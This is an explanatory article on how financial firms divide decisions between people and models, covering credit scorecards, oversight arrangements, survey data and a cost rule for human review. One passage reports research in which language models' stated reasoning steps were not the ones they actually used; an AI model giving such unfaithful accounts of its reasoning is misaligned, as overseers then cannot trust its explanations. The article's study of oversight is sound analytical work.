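# Decision support or autonomous decisions in financial services: why firms favour interpretable models and human oversight

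## What it means for a system to support a decision or to make it

Banks, insurers and trading firms use computer models to judge loan applications, price policies, catch fraud and place orders. In decision support, the model provides information, drafts or recommendations, and a person makes the decision. Such a tool is now usually called a co-pilot system. In autonomous decision-making, the model's output takes effect without a person approving the individual case. Firms also choose between models simple enough for a person to read, such as a table of points, and models so complex that even their developers need a separate method to explain the results.

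A common view is that financial firms, which answer to regulators and handle other people's money, prefer to use models they can interpret and to keep people in charge of decisions. A firm can have either preference without the other.

### One loan application, two designs

Suppose someone asks a bank for £8,000 to buy a used car. A loan officer sees the applicant's income, debts and repayment record, along with a credit score slightly below the bank's usual minimum. The officer reads that the applicant's only missed payment was during a hospital stay, and approves the loan anyway. A decision that departs from the system's recommendation in this way is called an override.

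On the bank's website the same applicant types in the same details. The software fetches the credit record, computes the same score, compares it with the minimum and displays a refusal within seconds. Nobody at the bank looks at the application. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives a loan website with an instant yes or no as an example of automated decision-making in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*

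Both designs involve three distinct steps: a prediction, a decision and an execution. The prediction estimates how likely the applicant is to repay. Poon (2012), in *What Lenders See*, a history of the American scoring company Fair Isaac, describes a scale from the 1970s on which a score between 220 and 239 meant about twenty good loans for each bad one. Every further 20 points doubled the odds. An applicant who scores 230 is therefore estimated to have about twenty-to-one odds of repaying, both in the branch and on the website.

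Whether twenty to one is good enough depends on the lender. The applicant gets the car if the lender's minimum score, or cut-off, is 220, but is refused on the same prediction if it is 240. Poon describes two opening strategies that Fair Isaac proposed to lenders. They could make as many loans as before and have fewer defaults, or accept the old default rate and lend to more people. Both are business choices, which the lender would still have to make however much the prediction improved. Execution comes next, when the bank pays out the money or sends the refusal.

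The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), does not count the people who design a system as taking part in its decisions, so managers did not make the website's decision by choosing the cut-off. The design stage comes long before any real case and cannot alter a specific outcome. The system makes the decision when it evaluates a particular person's data and reaches a judgement about that person. By contrast, a business that settles in advance which payment cards it accepts has made that decision itself, and its software only applies the rule. A credit score fits this distinction a little awkwardly, because it is also a rule that somebody fixed beforehand. But it does assess the individual, and the ICO lists automatic refusal of an online credit application among the decisions with significant effects.

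### Automated scoring before modern AI

Neither design is new. Before credit scoring, underwriters read each application and judged it from experience, sometimes using house rules. This was slow and expensive, and two underwriters could weigh the same fact differently. Two former employees of the Stanford Research Institute founded Fair Isaac in 1956. The company wrote to fifty large lenders offering a statistical alternative, and one replied. By 1958, according to Poon, Fair Isaac had installed its first commercial scoring tool at that lender, a consumer finance company in St. Louis.

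The tool was a scorecard, a printed table of points for each characteristic of the applicant, such as years in the current job, to be added up and compared with a cut-off. Its inventors thought of it as a simple aid for the person granting credit. Clerks at the counter did the sums by hand, so ten to twelve questions was the ideal number, and Fair Isaac avoided multiplication because it caused mistakes. The first scorecards were easy to read mainly because clerks had to use them, and regulation became a reason only later.

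Even when scorecards were made of cardboard, scoring moved the decision from branch underwriters to head office. Head office could issue one cut-off to all its branches instead of hoping that underwriters would interpret a phrase like "decrease losses" in the same way. A clerk who added up the points and followed the cut-off was carrying out a decision rule, much as the website's software does now.

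Computers then took over the clerk's arithmetic. In testimony to Congress, Staten (2008) described a shift over the previous 25 years from manual, judgemental systems to scoring as a standard tool. In 1995 the government-sponsored enterprises that back much of the American mortgage market adopted Fair Isaac's FICO scores, and automated underwriting software spread them through the industry. By 2007, when the Federal Reserve published its *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects*, lenders could use a score to support an underwriter's judgement or as the sole basis for the decision. Lenders were thus automating decisions about borrowers decades before the language models that prompt most of the present debate.

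### Forms of human oversight

Many arrangements lie between the officer who reads every file and the website that nobody watches. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities, described the common ones in its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026).

With a human in the loop, a person approves every decision before it takes effect. The FSB suggests this where accuracy matters more than speed, as in approving a health insurance claim. With a human on the loop, the system acts and a person steps in periodically or when an alert calls for it. A bank's chatbot, for example, might answer routine questions alone and pass a conversation to staff when it detects that a customer is frustrated. With a human in command, a person sets the system's limits and degree of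 autonomy but does not review individual cases. The FSB has this form in mind for highly autonomous systems, especially AI agents, which are usually built on a language model and use software tools to plan and carry out several steps towards a goal.

The FSB's list also includes a kill switch and contestability, which firms can combine with any of these. A kill switch lets a person halt the system, as trading firms do with a malfunctioning algorithm, or gradually return it to human operation. Contestability lets customers appeal a decision, such as a loan refusal. A person reviews the decision only after it has taken effect, and only if the customer appeals. The ICO describes a bank whose algorithm decides in real time whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, with human review if the customer challenges the outcome. The ICO still counts that decision as automated, because the review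 comes too late to influence it.

Software can also do some of the monitoring, in an arrangement the FSB calls AI-in-the-loop. It tracks performance and raises alerts, and people respond to them. A firm with hundreds of models may have little alternative, but its staff then depend on one system's alerts to know when to check another.

### A scale from co-pilot to autonomous system

Engineers have long graded automation in levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles. The levels of driving automation for cars follow the same idea. For finance, *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, uses five levels, each named after the role left to the human, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). The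 examples below are from Mills.

| Level | Role of the human | Division of work | Example in a financial firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The human uses AI as a tool, on demand | An analyst asks for a summary of a customer's identity-check file |
| 2 | Collaborator | Human and AI work on the task together | An investigator and the AI build a money-laundering case file, testing hypotheses |
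| 3 | Consultant | AI recommends, the human decides | AI recommends loans to small businesses; underwriters guide the edge cases |
| 4 | Approver | AI prepares, the human authorises | AI investigates suspicious activity and drafts the report to the authorities; an analyst approves the filing |
| 5 | Observer | AI acts within set boundaries, the human monitors | AI monitors how customers fare and selects interventions; a committee oversees the results |

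"Co-pilot" and "autonomous" are the two ends of this scale, and the levels between them are less clear-cut than they look in the table. Mills says the human decides at level 3, yet in the lending example the underwriters guide only edge cases. If ordinary applications go through on the AI's recommendation alone, most borrowers get an autonomous decision. Level 4 is similarly ambiguous. An analyst who approves every filing is in the loop, but Mills also describes the approver as signing off "key steps", which leaves the other steps to the system.

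The labels can mislead. Feng and colleagues place products sold as "copilots" at level 1, where the user plans and the agent acts only on request or with approval. In everyday use, the word also covers tools that recommend a decision, which belong at a higher level. "Consultant" is more misleading because it can refer to either party. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out one scale on which the AI is the consultant, called in by a human, and another on which the user is the consultant to an agent that leads the work. It is safer to classify a real system by what happens to a case if the human does nothing; if the case waits, the human is in the loop.

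Mills also separates autonomy from automation. When a bank puts a newer model into a loan assessment that was already automatic, nobody's role changes, and Mills considers the effect on AI autonomy small. That makes sense for tracking how work inside firms is changing. For the applicant, though, the website's refusal is an autonomous decision both before and after the upgrade.

People may stop short of level 5 for reasons other than the quality of the technology. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from a system's capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple, well-bounded task. Whether a lender keeps an officer in the loop or automates fully therefore doesn't show how good its model is.

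### When approval changes nothing

A system's role on paper may differ from its role in practice. Suppose the bank sends every website application to an officer, who sees the system's recommendation and must click "approve" or "reject". The officer has 240 cases in an eight-hour day, or two minutes for each, and soon clicks whatever the system recommends without opening the files. The officer now adds only a delay and an employee's name to each decision, and every applicant gets the result the system would have given if it were fully autonomous.

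Feng and colleagues raise this danger at the approver level, where disengaged users may fall into "meaningless rubber stamping". Experimenters have studied a related problem at length: automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny. Under the ICO's draft guidance, a decision is solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement, and a token gesture does not count. The reviewer needs the authority to change the outcome, enough training to understand the system's logic and limits, and access to the relevant facts, and must use them in every decision. Spot checks are not enough because some people's cases would never be reviewed. In an impact assessment published alongside the draft, the ICO (2026) reported evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

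It is hard to tell from a low override rate whether officers are really reviewing a model's outputs, because a careful officer working with an accurate model would also agree with it nearly all the time. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises an earlier ICO position, which sensibly treats routine agreement as a problem when reviewers also cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed the outputs. Incentives can also encourage agreement, since an officer who expects blame for each override that ends in default, but none for following the model, has a good reason to follow it.

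### Models that people can read and models that need explaining

A model is interpretable if its own structure shows how the inputs produce the output. Scorecards are interpretable because anyone with the table of points can see how many an applicant lost for a short time in the job. So are small decision trees, which sort applicants through a short series of yes-or-no questions.

Gradient boosting, a method that many lenders use, combines many trees of the same sort, each correcting the errors of those before it. A person could read any one tree, but the prediction is the sum of all their outputs, and nobody can keep track of hundreds of small corrections at once. This makes it a black-box model, meaning one too complex for a person to follow from input to output. Language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to analyse and produce language, are even harder to follow. The FSB gives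 the example of an insurer whose supplier admits that it does not fully understand how its own language model arrives at a given output.

For black-box models, firms use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. Shapley values, for instance, divide a prediction among the inputs, so a lender can state that existing debts counted most heavily against an applicant. An explanation can be local, covering one applicant, or global, covering what drives the model across all borrowers. Both kinds are estimates of what the model did. The FSB warns that these estimates can shift when inputs are correlated, as income and house value might be, and that some explanation methods rely on further models of their own. A scorecard's calculation is itself the explanation, so this kind of error cannot arise.

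Language models will give fluent reasons for their answers on request, but these reasons are weaker evidence than they appear to be. The FSB's insurer prompts its model to set out the steps behind each answer, but knows of research in which the steps a model described were not the ones it had used.

The terminology is not settled. The FSB uses "explainability" for how far humans can understand the way a model gets from inputs to outputs, and treats it as a continuum. This is reasonable, since a scorecard with two hundred characteristics would be hard for anyone to follow. Transparency also depends on who is reading the model. Fair Isaac advised lenders not to reveal the point values, in case applicants changed their answers, so the early scorecards were transparent to the lender but only partly so to the borrower. A readable model also does not explain why a characteristic is associated with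 repayment. Poon recounts that Fair Isaac's analysts tested large numbers of variables and kept the combination that best separated good accounts from bad, without needing a theory of the cause.

### Two separate choices

Who decides and what kind of model the firm uses are independent questions, and all four combinations are possible.

| | Interpretable model | Black-box model |
|---|---|---|
| **No person approves the case** | *Automated scorecard:* a website adds up the points and refuses anyone below the cut-off | *Automated black box:* a gradient-boosting model raises or lowers credit card limits in real time |
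| **A person decides the case** | *Person with a scorecard:* a loan officer sees the points and may override the result | *Person with a language model:* a claims handler reads a model's summary of a claim and decides what to pay |

A lender can automate fully because its model is simple and well understood, which puts it in the upper left-hand corner. The FSB's insurer is in the lower right. It accepted a model that nobody can read, but gave it to only some of its claims staff, required qualified people to check the output and let none of it go directly to customers. People commonly place cautious financial firms in the lower left, where a person decides with the help of a scorecard, but neither of these examples belongs there.

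In that last case, human review makes up for the model's opacity, and how well it can do so depends on what the reviewer must check. A claims handler can compare a summary with the claim documents and find the mistake without knowing how the model works. A loan officer who receives a default probability from a black box has nothing comparable to check it against. The officer can look for facts that the model missed, such as the stay in hospital, but can begin to judge whether the probability was sound only as many similar loans are repaid or default.

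## What firms report about their use of AI

Most of the evidence on which of these designs financial firms choose comes from the firms themselves, through surveys and accounts of their own projects. In Britain, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed firms about machine learning and AI in 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026. Firms often report using complex models but rarely report AI that acts without any human involvement.

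### The UK survey of 2024

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2024) is based on a survey of 118 firms. Fifty were UK banks, 19 were insurers and 18 were international banks answering for their UK operations. The others included asset managers, payment companies and non-bank lenders. Three-quarters of respondents already used AI, compared with 58% in 2022, and another 10% planned to start within three years.

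Many of the detailed results count uses, meaning separate applications of AI to a task. The median respondent reported nine uses, while the medians for large UK and international banks were 39 and 49 respectively. About nine firms had more than 50 uses each, so together they must have reported at least 450. The fifty or so firms with ten uses or fewer cannot have had more than about 500 between them. Percentages of uses therefore reflect large banks more than the typical firm.

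Firms said that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making. The Bank of England classed 24% of those, or about 13% of all uses, as semi-autonomous. A semi-autonomous system makes a range of decisions alone but is designed to involve a person in critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of all uses involved fully autonomous decision-making.

That 2% understates how often a system decides alone. Suppose a lender's software decides 95 out of 100 applications and passes the five hardest to an underwriter. Under the Bank of England's definition, this software is semi-autonomous, even though no person approved 95 of the 100 decisions.

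In the survey, firms also rated the materiality of each use, or how much it matters to the firm. They rated 62% of uses as low, 22% as medium and 16% as high. They could consider the money at stake, the number of customers affected and the possible effect on the firm's solvency. Low and medium ratings were most common in operations and IT, and high ratings in general insurance, risk and compliance, and retail banking. A low rating does not always mean low stakes for the customer. For example, a model for small car loans may barely affect a bank's solvency but still determine whether somebody can buy the car they need to get to work.

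Gradient boosting was the most common type of model, with 32% of uses. Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, came second with 10%. Random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees, and single decision trees followed. Linear models, which add up weighted inputs much as a scorecard does, ranked lower.

Among firms using AI, 81% used some method to explain their models. The most common was feature importance, a general ranking of the inputs by influence, which 72% of firms used. Shapley values came next at 64%, and over half of firms used three or more methods. These are shares of firms, not models, so the 81% would include a bank that explained only one of its forty models.

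Explanation methods had not given most firms a full understanding of their systems. Of the firms using AI or planning to, 46% said they only partially understood the technologies they used, and 34% said they understood them completely. The Bank of England attributed the gaps in understanding largely to models from outside suppliers. Suppliers had done most of the development or deployment work for a third of uses, up from 17% in 2022. Mathematical complexity is only part of the problem, since a bank can also fail to understand a simple model if the supplier keeps its workings secret.

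### Agents in the 2026 survey

The Bank of England published *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey in the series, on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included the questions on agents. The share of firms using AI rose to 86%, though the regulators warned that changes in the respondents and the survey's scope limit comparison with earlier years.

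The mix of technology had changed more than the number of users. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, made up 56% of all reported systems. In 2024, foundation models, the large general-purpose models that most generative AI runs on, had made up 17% of uses. The two categories differ a little, but the gap is so wide that generative AI's share almost certainly rose.

Four-fifths of the firms that completed the full survey had deployed AI agents, and another 14% planned to deploy them within a year. Firms could report agents at more than one level of autonomy.

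| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Initiate and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The last row represents about two firms. It is not comparable with the 2% figure for 2024, which was a share of uses and covered every kind of AI. The two figures therefore do not show that the level of autonomy stayed the same over the two years.

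The second row may matter more. Agents that need approval had a separate category, so agents that act within predefined rules presumably do not need approval for each action. If so, nearly half of these firms already had agents that take some actions alone, within limits that people set.

Firms used agents mostly for office productivity and coding, and were much more reluctant to use them for some other tasks. Only 16% used them for automated messages to customers, or 34% including plans for the next year. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within the year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. This is better evidence of caution than the headline 2%, because "executing trades" is less open to interpretation than "broad autonomy". But the question covered only agents, so the 9% would probably not include a gradient-boosting model that approves loans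 by itself, which is not an agent in the usual sense.

Mills nevertheless sees firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. The technology trade body techUK, in *Agents of Change* (2026), reports that agents already detect fraud in live contact centres and that AI is changing how insurers price supply chain risk, and stresses that these are working systems, not pilots. techUK represents companies that sell such systems, so its examples are better evidence that these uses are possible than that they are common.

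### A global sample with more fintechs

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) covers a broader group of 628 respondents in 151 jurisdictions: 203 fintechs, 149 traditional financial institutions, 146 AI suppliers and 130 regulators. Among the financial firms, 81% were adopting AI at some level, but only 14% considered it transformational for their strategy.

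Classical machine learning, which includes gradient boosting, was still the most widely adopted category, at 75%. Generative AI had reached 71% and agentic AI 52%, with more than half of the firms using agents still running pilots. Firms also reported using generative AI and agents more widely than supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, such as past loans marked as repaid or defaulted.

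Classical machine learning, the category that includes supervised learning, still leads, so this does not show that language models have overtaken credit models. The Cambridge researchers suggest that generative AI and agents may be easier to adopt because providers sell them ready-made. Their other results fit that explanation, since 63% of firms ran internal workflows on outside foundation models and 53% spent less than $100,000 a year on AI. A small lender can quickly buy access to a language model but needs years of repayment records to build a good model for predicting defaults.

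Most of the common uses were internal. 79% of firms were piloting or using AI for process automation, 75% for data visualisation, 75% for software engineering and 69% for data and knowledge management. Customer support, at 74%, was the only one of the top five uses that was not internal. More than half of the firms were also piloting or using AI for decisions about customers, with 57% doing so in fraud detection and 54% in credit risk modelling.

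Fintechs outnumbered traditional institutions in the sample, which raises the totals, since fintechs were ahead on agents by 57% to 45%. Berchem points out in *An eye on AI in financial services* that the survey's breadth is also an advantage, because it includes smaller firms as well as the big global ones.

### What the tools do and who approves the result

Survey categories don't show how people and software divide the work. The case studies that the FSB collected from unnamed financial firms give a clearer picture.

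At one large international bank, an AI agent looks for new patterns of fraud and writes rules to detect them. Fraud analysts must approve every rule before it goes live. The agent has helped to write or update three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. The bank says the agent contributed to a fall of more than 20% in fraud losses between the first half of its 2025 financial year and the same period of 2026. Other changes over that year could also have reduced the losses.

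A medium-sized commercial bank built an "AI Approver Assistant" for loans to small businesses. It extracts figures from financial documents, drafts the written case for the loan and flags possible risks. Preparing a preliminary proposal used to take more than a day and now takes 15 minutes. The bank reported over 80% accuracy in extracting financial data, and its credit approvers rated more than 70% of the generated content as valuable reference material. A wrong debt figure could change a lending decision, so as long as the tool makes extraction errors, a careful bank has a practical reason to keep the human approver even if regulations don't require one.

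An international insurer uses AI at an earlier stage of the sale. Its sales staff send about 4,000 enquiries a month to the underwriting team, which used to spend one to three days on each preliminary assessment. Software now drafts each assessment in about 45 seconds, and an underwriter reviews it. With close to 200 drafts per working day, the time underwriters have for each review now matters more than drafting speed.

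The FSB says that insurers have historically relied on rule-based systems and are gradually replacing or supplementing them with more sophisticated AI in claims, underwriting and fraud detection. In the 2024 UK survey, 18 of the 19 insurers that responded (95%) used AI, the highest share of any sector.

Some tools only identify cases for staff to review. One large regional bank's models flag small businesses whose cash flow is deteriorating, and its staff then discuss new repayment terms with the borrower. The bank says that in 2022 it identified, at least three months ahead, more than 95% of the small-business loans that went bad, and that over 80% of the at-risk borrowers it identified avoided default. The first figure does not show how many healthy businesses were also flagged, and the second includes some borrowers who would have recovered without help.

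Other systems make decisions themselves, including some that matter a great deal to customers. Several banks use gradient boosting or neural networks, which are black-box models, to approve or decline applications for credit cards, car loans and higher credit limits. These models often use unconventional data such as cash flow records.

Named firms restrict AI's autonomy most firmly in trading. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article that summarises Financial Times reporting. The FSB likewise found little evidence of generative AI trading fully autonomously. Some firms are exploring agents that scan the news, generate trading signals and prepare order instructions.

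The scope of the ban depends on what counts as AI. The FSB also lists algorithmic and high-frequency trading among current uses of AI in capital markets, and no person can approve each order in a system that trades in fractions of a second. The four firms' rule most likely applies to newer systems that would choose what to buy and sell, and not to older trading algorithms.

### A bank that kept its old trading model

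Another of the FSB's cases describes a system that a large international bank dropped. Firms publicise such systems far less often than the ones they launch. The bank expected a machine-learning model to outperform the non-AI model already in use in its trading business, and it built and tested a first version.

The new model did not consistently beat the old one, and it fell short on stability, among other areas. The bank also found that the training data did not represent the data the model would process in production, so even good test results might not have lasted. Other parts of the model did not fully match the deployment conditions. The model's behaviour was also harder to assess because it was more complex. The bank postponed further deployment and kept the existing model.

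The bank had been willing to adopt the complex model and changed its mind when the results disappointed, so its decision does not show a preference for simplicity alone. Better performance might have justified the extra burden of complexity. The FSB also does not describe the old model, and a model without AI can still be hard to interpret. The case suggests that a complex model must perform well enough to justify its complexity, and that some do not. It cannot show how often this happens, because it concerns one bank that the FSB selected as an example of sound practice.

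### The reasons firms give

In the 2024 UK survey, 79% of firms named transparency and explainability as a constraint on their use of AI, but only 16% called it a large one. More firms reported large constraints from the safety, security and robustness of models (19%) and from a shortage of skilled staff (25%). Explainability matters to firms, but some of their caution comes from being unable to hire enough people to build and check these systems.

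Firms cited data protection and privacy rules more than any other regulatory constraint, and 23% called them a large one. They seem less worried about AI regulation itself. In late 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, held roundtables on barriers to adoption. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that participants broadly supported the existing approach and saw no immediate need for AI-specific rules. In the Cambridge survey, 69% of financial firms ranked clearer regulatory guidance as a priority. A bank can support the existing approach and still want clearer guidance if it is unsure how a general rule about models applies to a chatbot.

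Firms that fear AI errors have a reason to keep people involved even where the law does not require it. In the Cambridge survey, 70% of financial firms named unreliable outputs and hallucinations (plausible statements that a language model has made up) as a top risk, and 55% were worried about losing human oversight. Concern about losing oversight was 60% among traditional institutions and 42% among regulators.

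That last comparison weakens the idea that firms keep people in charge only because regulators insist, but does not refute it, because firms bear the consequences when something goes wrong. Regulators most often placed primary responsibility for AI on the financial institution, with 38% doing so compared with 18% of financial firms. A bank that expects its supervisor to blame it for a system's mistake has good reason to worry about losing control of that system, whether or not it agrees that it should be held responsible.

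The FSB says that better predictions may justify using a less explainable model in some kinds of fraud detection, but that lending and insurance underwriting may call for more explainability because of their potential effect on customers. It also finds that banks are more cautious about using AI for core financial decisions in customer-facing business, and attributes this to concerns about explainability and higher risk. However, some banks already use complex models for credit cards and car loans.

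Human approval is also becoming harder to sustain, and firms may lose the ability to have a person check everything even if they still want to. In *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*, Jakubowski (2026) reports that industry participants have told the Bank of England that traditional methods of validation and control are under strain as generative and agentic systems enter core processes. The Cambridge researchers give the example of software engineering, where AI now writes so much code, so quickly, that manual review is increasingly ineffective.

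### Who answers, and what they count

Estimates of the share of financial firms that use AI range from about a fifth to nearly all. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* gives the lowest figure, citing an official survey from early 2025. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector’s ‘connective tissue’* gives the highest, which comes from Finastra, a company that sells software to banks.

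| Where the figure appears | Who answered | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| UK government | Financial and real estate firms, early 2025 | 21% |
| Bank of England, 2024 | 118 UK financial firms | 75% |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | 352 fintechs and traditional institutions worldwide | 81% |
| DIGIT, on the 2026 UK survey | 196 UK financial firms | 86% |
| Computer Weekly, on Finastra's survey | UK financial services firms | 99% |

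Firm size explains part of the gap. In the government's survey, large firms across the economy were more than twice as likely as small ones to have adopted AI, and a sample that includes small companies and estate agents will produce a low figure. Willingness to answer probably matters too. The UK regulators' 2026 survey was voluntary and open only until 31 July (Berchem, 2026, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*). Firms with an AI team and something to report have more reason to fill in a long questionnaire.

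Figures on autonomy differ even more. In a June 2026 report cited by Banking Dive, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, said that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. That is about 58% of all the firms, compared with 2% in the UK survey. Different definitions of autonomy could explain most of this difference. If an agent that acts within predefined rules counts as autonomous, the UK figure rises to at least 46%.

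Firms' answers may also depend on who is asking. A bank has a reason to tell its regulator that its systems are well supervised, while a fintech answering a survey about innovation may prefer to seem advanced. Nobody appears to have checked whether the people overseeing these semi-autonomous systems examine the cases that reach them. Written policies may be more common than active oversight. Among firms that completed the 2026 UK survey, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and about as many reported periodic reviews of their systems.

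### Simple models, or complex ones with safeguards

Financial firms report wide use of models that are hard to interpret, which suggests that they do not strongly prefer interpretable ones. In the 2024 UK survey, gradient boosting and transformers made up 42% of uses, and neither is interpretable by itself. Random forests and most neural networks are also hard to interpret, so the total share is higher. By 2026, more than half of reported systems were generative AI, which is even harder to interpret.

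However, these surveys leave out any model that a firm does not regard as AI, which probably excludes many simple models, although some firms did list linear models in 2024. For example, a lender with twenty old scorecards and one new gradient-boosting model could reasonably report only the new model, and would then appear to use nothing but black boxes. The surveys therefore cannot show what proportion of all financial models are interpretable, but they do show that when firms adopt something they call AI, they usually accept a complex model and try to explain it afterwards.

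Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that UK firms rated as highly material in 2026, up from 35% two years earlier. Only 24% of firms said they understood third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, according to 凤凰网. Among respondents, 34% named limited transparency as a major constraint on using third-party AI. Firms may sincerely prefer models they can understand, but they put capability and cost first. They buy opaque systems even though they evidently dislike opacity, perhaps because few of them could build a competitive language model.

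Firms may accept black boxes mainly where little is at stake. They rated 62% of their AI uses as low in materiality and concentrated AI in internal operations, which lends this some support. They rated 71% of foundation-model uses as low and 12% as high, so they kept these black boxes to minor tasks slightly more than AI in general. But the Bank of England's 2024 results don't break down materiality for gradient boosting or by level of autonomy, so the important uses could be mostly simple and closely supervised, or they could include many of the gradient-boosting models. Some banks approve credit cards with such models, so at least some high-stakes uses are complex.

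The evidence of a preference for human oversight is stronger. Firms report little full autonomy in either UK survey, and very few plan to let agents make trades, payments or decisions about customers. But a count of uses does not show how many decisions each one makes. For example, a bank might have 100 uses of AI, two of them fully autonomous. If those two each make a million decisions a day and the other 98 each help with a thousand, the autonomous systems account for 2% of the uses and about 95% of the decisions.

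The bank whose analysts approve every new fraud rule processes millions of payments a day, far more than any team could inspect. Once a rule is live, software applies it to payments without an analyst reviewing each one.

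## Theory of when a firm should let a model decide

A firm that cannot have people check every case must choose which ones they review. In the simplest theory, the firm compares the cost of a human check with the losses it prevents. Other theories also account for the reviewer's motivation, or for a regulator who cannot read the lender's model.

### A rule for human review

Suppose a model has decided on a loan application and the lender can pay somebody to check the decision before it takes effect. Whether the check is worth paying for depends on five quantities:

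- *p*, the chance that the model is wrong on this case
- *L*, the cost of a wrong decision
- *c*, the cost of the review
- *q*, the share of the model's errors that the reviewer corrects
- *s*, the share of the model's correct outputs that the reviewer spoils by changing them

The model is wrong with probability *p*, and the reviewer then corrects it with probability *q*, so review saves *pqL* per case on average. The model is right with probability 1 − *p*, and the reviewer then spoils the decision with probability *s*, which costs (1 − *p*)*sL*. Review pays when the saving exceeds this loss by more than the cost of the review:

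*pqL* − (1 − *p*)*sL* > *c*

Solving for *p* gives the threshold above which a case should go to a person:

*p* > (*c*/*L* + *s*) / (*q* + *s*)

For example, a lender might lose $2,000 on each wrong decision and pay $25 per review, with reviewers who correct 40% of the model's errors and spoil 2% of its correct outputs. Review is worth its cost to this lender when the model's probability of error exceeds 0.0325 divided by 0.42, or about 7.7%. The input values are illustrative, though experiments and field studies have measured real ones.

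If the model is wrong on 10% of 1,000 applications, the reviewers correct 40 of its 100 errors and wrongly overturn 18 of its 900 correct decisions. The lender gains 22 correct decisions, worth $44,000, and pays $25,000 for the reviews. If the model is wrong on only 3%, the reviewers correct 12 errors and wrongly overturn about 19 correct decisions. The lender still pays $25,000 but ends up with about 7 more wrong decisions than it would have had without them.

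Many versions of this calculation leave out the reviewer's mistakes. The standard version, used in *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), sends a case to review when the chance of a fault exceeds *c*/*L*. This is the rule above with *q* = 1 and *s* = 0, and it would put this lender's threshold at 1.25%. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) also assumes perfect reviewers, to isolate the effects of the threshold and the review budget. A lender that based its policy on this assumption would review far too many cases.

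*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) assumes that reviewers make errors at a fixed rate. If 2% of reviewed cases are still wrong, this lender's threshold is 3.25%. A fixed rate suits a reviewer who redoes the work from scratch, for example by rereading an amount on a bank statement, while separate values for *q* and *s* suit one who starts from the model's answer and decides whether to change it.

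### Why high stakes are not enough

If a wrong decision costs $200,000 instead of $2,000, the threshold falls only from 7.7% to about 4.8%. The $25 fee becomes trivial, but each correct decision that a reviewer spoils also costs $200,000. As the stakes rise further, the threshold falls towards *s*/(*q* + *s*), which is 4.76% here, but never below it. If the model is wrong 3% of the time, reviewing 1,000 of these larger cases would lose the firm about $1.5 million.

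High stakes justify spending more on human review only if the reviewers correct more decisions than they spoil. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, similarly prove that sending a group of cases to a person improves accuracy only if the person is more accurate than the model on those cases. This condition qualifies the common advice to match human oversight to risk. For example, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, recommend a human in the loop for medium and high risks and a human on the loop for low ones.

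Under this rule, therefore, better models weaken the case for review, even for very important decisions, unless reviewers improve too. Giving reviewers more time or better evidence may help more than adding reviewers. If this lender's staff wrongly changed 1% of correct outputs instead of 2%, the limit would fall to 2.4%.

The limit does not depend on *c*, so cheaper review does not change it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, that could look up lines in company financial statements. The reviewer was told that a lookup took 3 minutes and a missed error wasted 10 hours, so checking every line was worthwhile when the error rate exceeded 4.5%. It checked more as the stated error rate rose, and it missed no planted errors where it checked. Software like this could make *c* very small, but a firm would still need to know how often it changes correct figures.

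The two kinds of wrong decision also rarely cost the same. For a bank's fraud system, letting a fraudulent payment through might cost $2,000 and blocking a genuine one $50. With the same reviewers at $5 a check, it pays to review an approved payment once the chance of fraud exceeds about 0.75%. It pays to review a blocked payment only if it is more than 75% likely to be genuine, because a reviewer who releases a fraudulent one costs the bank $2,000. These thresholds count only the bank's costs, and a customer whose card fails at a hospital might put the cost of a wrongly blocked payment well above $50.

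### When the person and the model make the same mistakes

A reviewer's overall accuracy does not show how many of a model's errors the reviewer will correct. Suppose that a model and a loan officer are each right on 900 of 1,000 applications and wrong on the same 100, perhaps because both relied on the same forged payslips. The officer corrects none of the model's errors, so *q* is zero and review cannot be worthwhile, however high the stakes.

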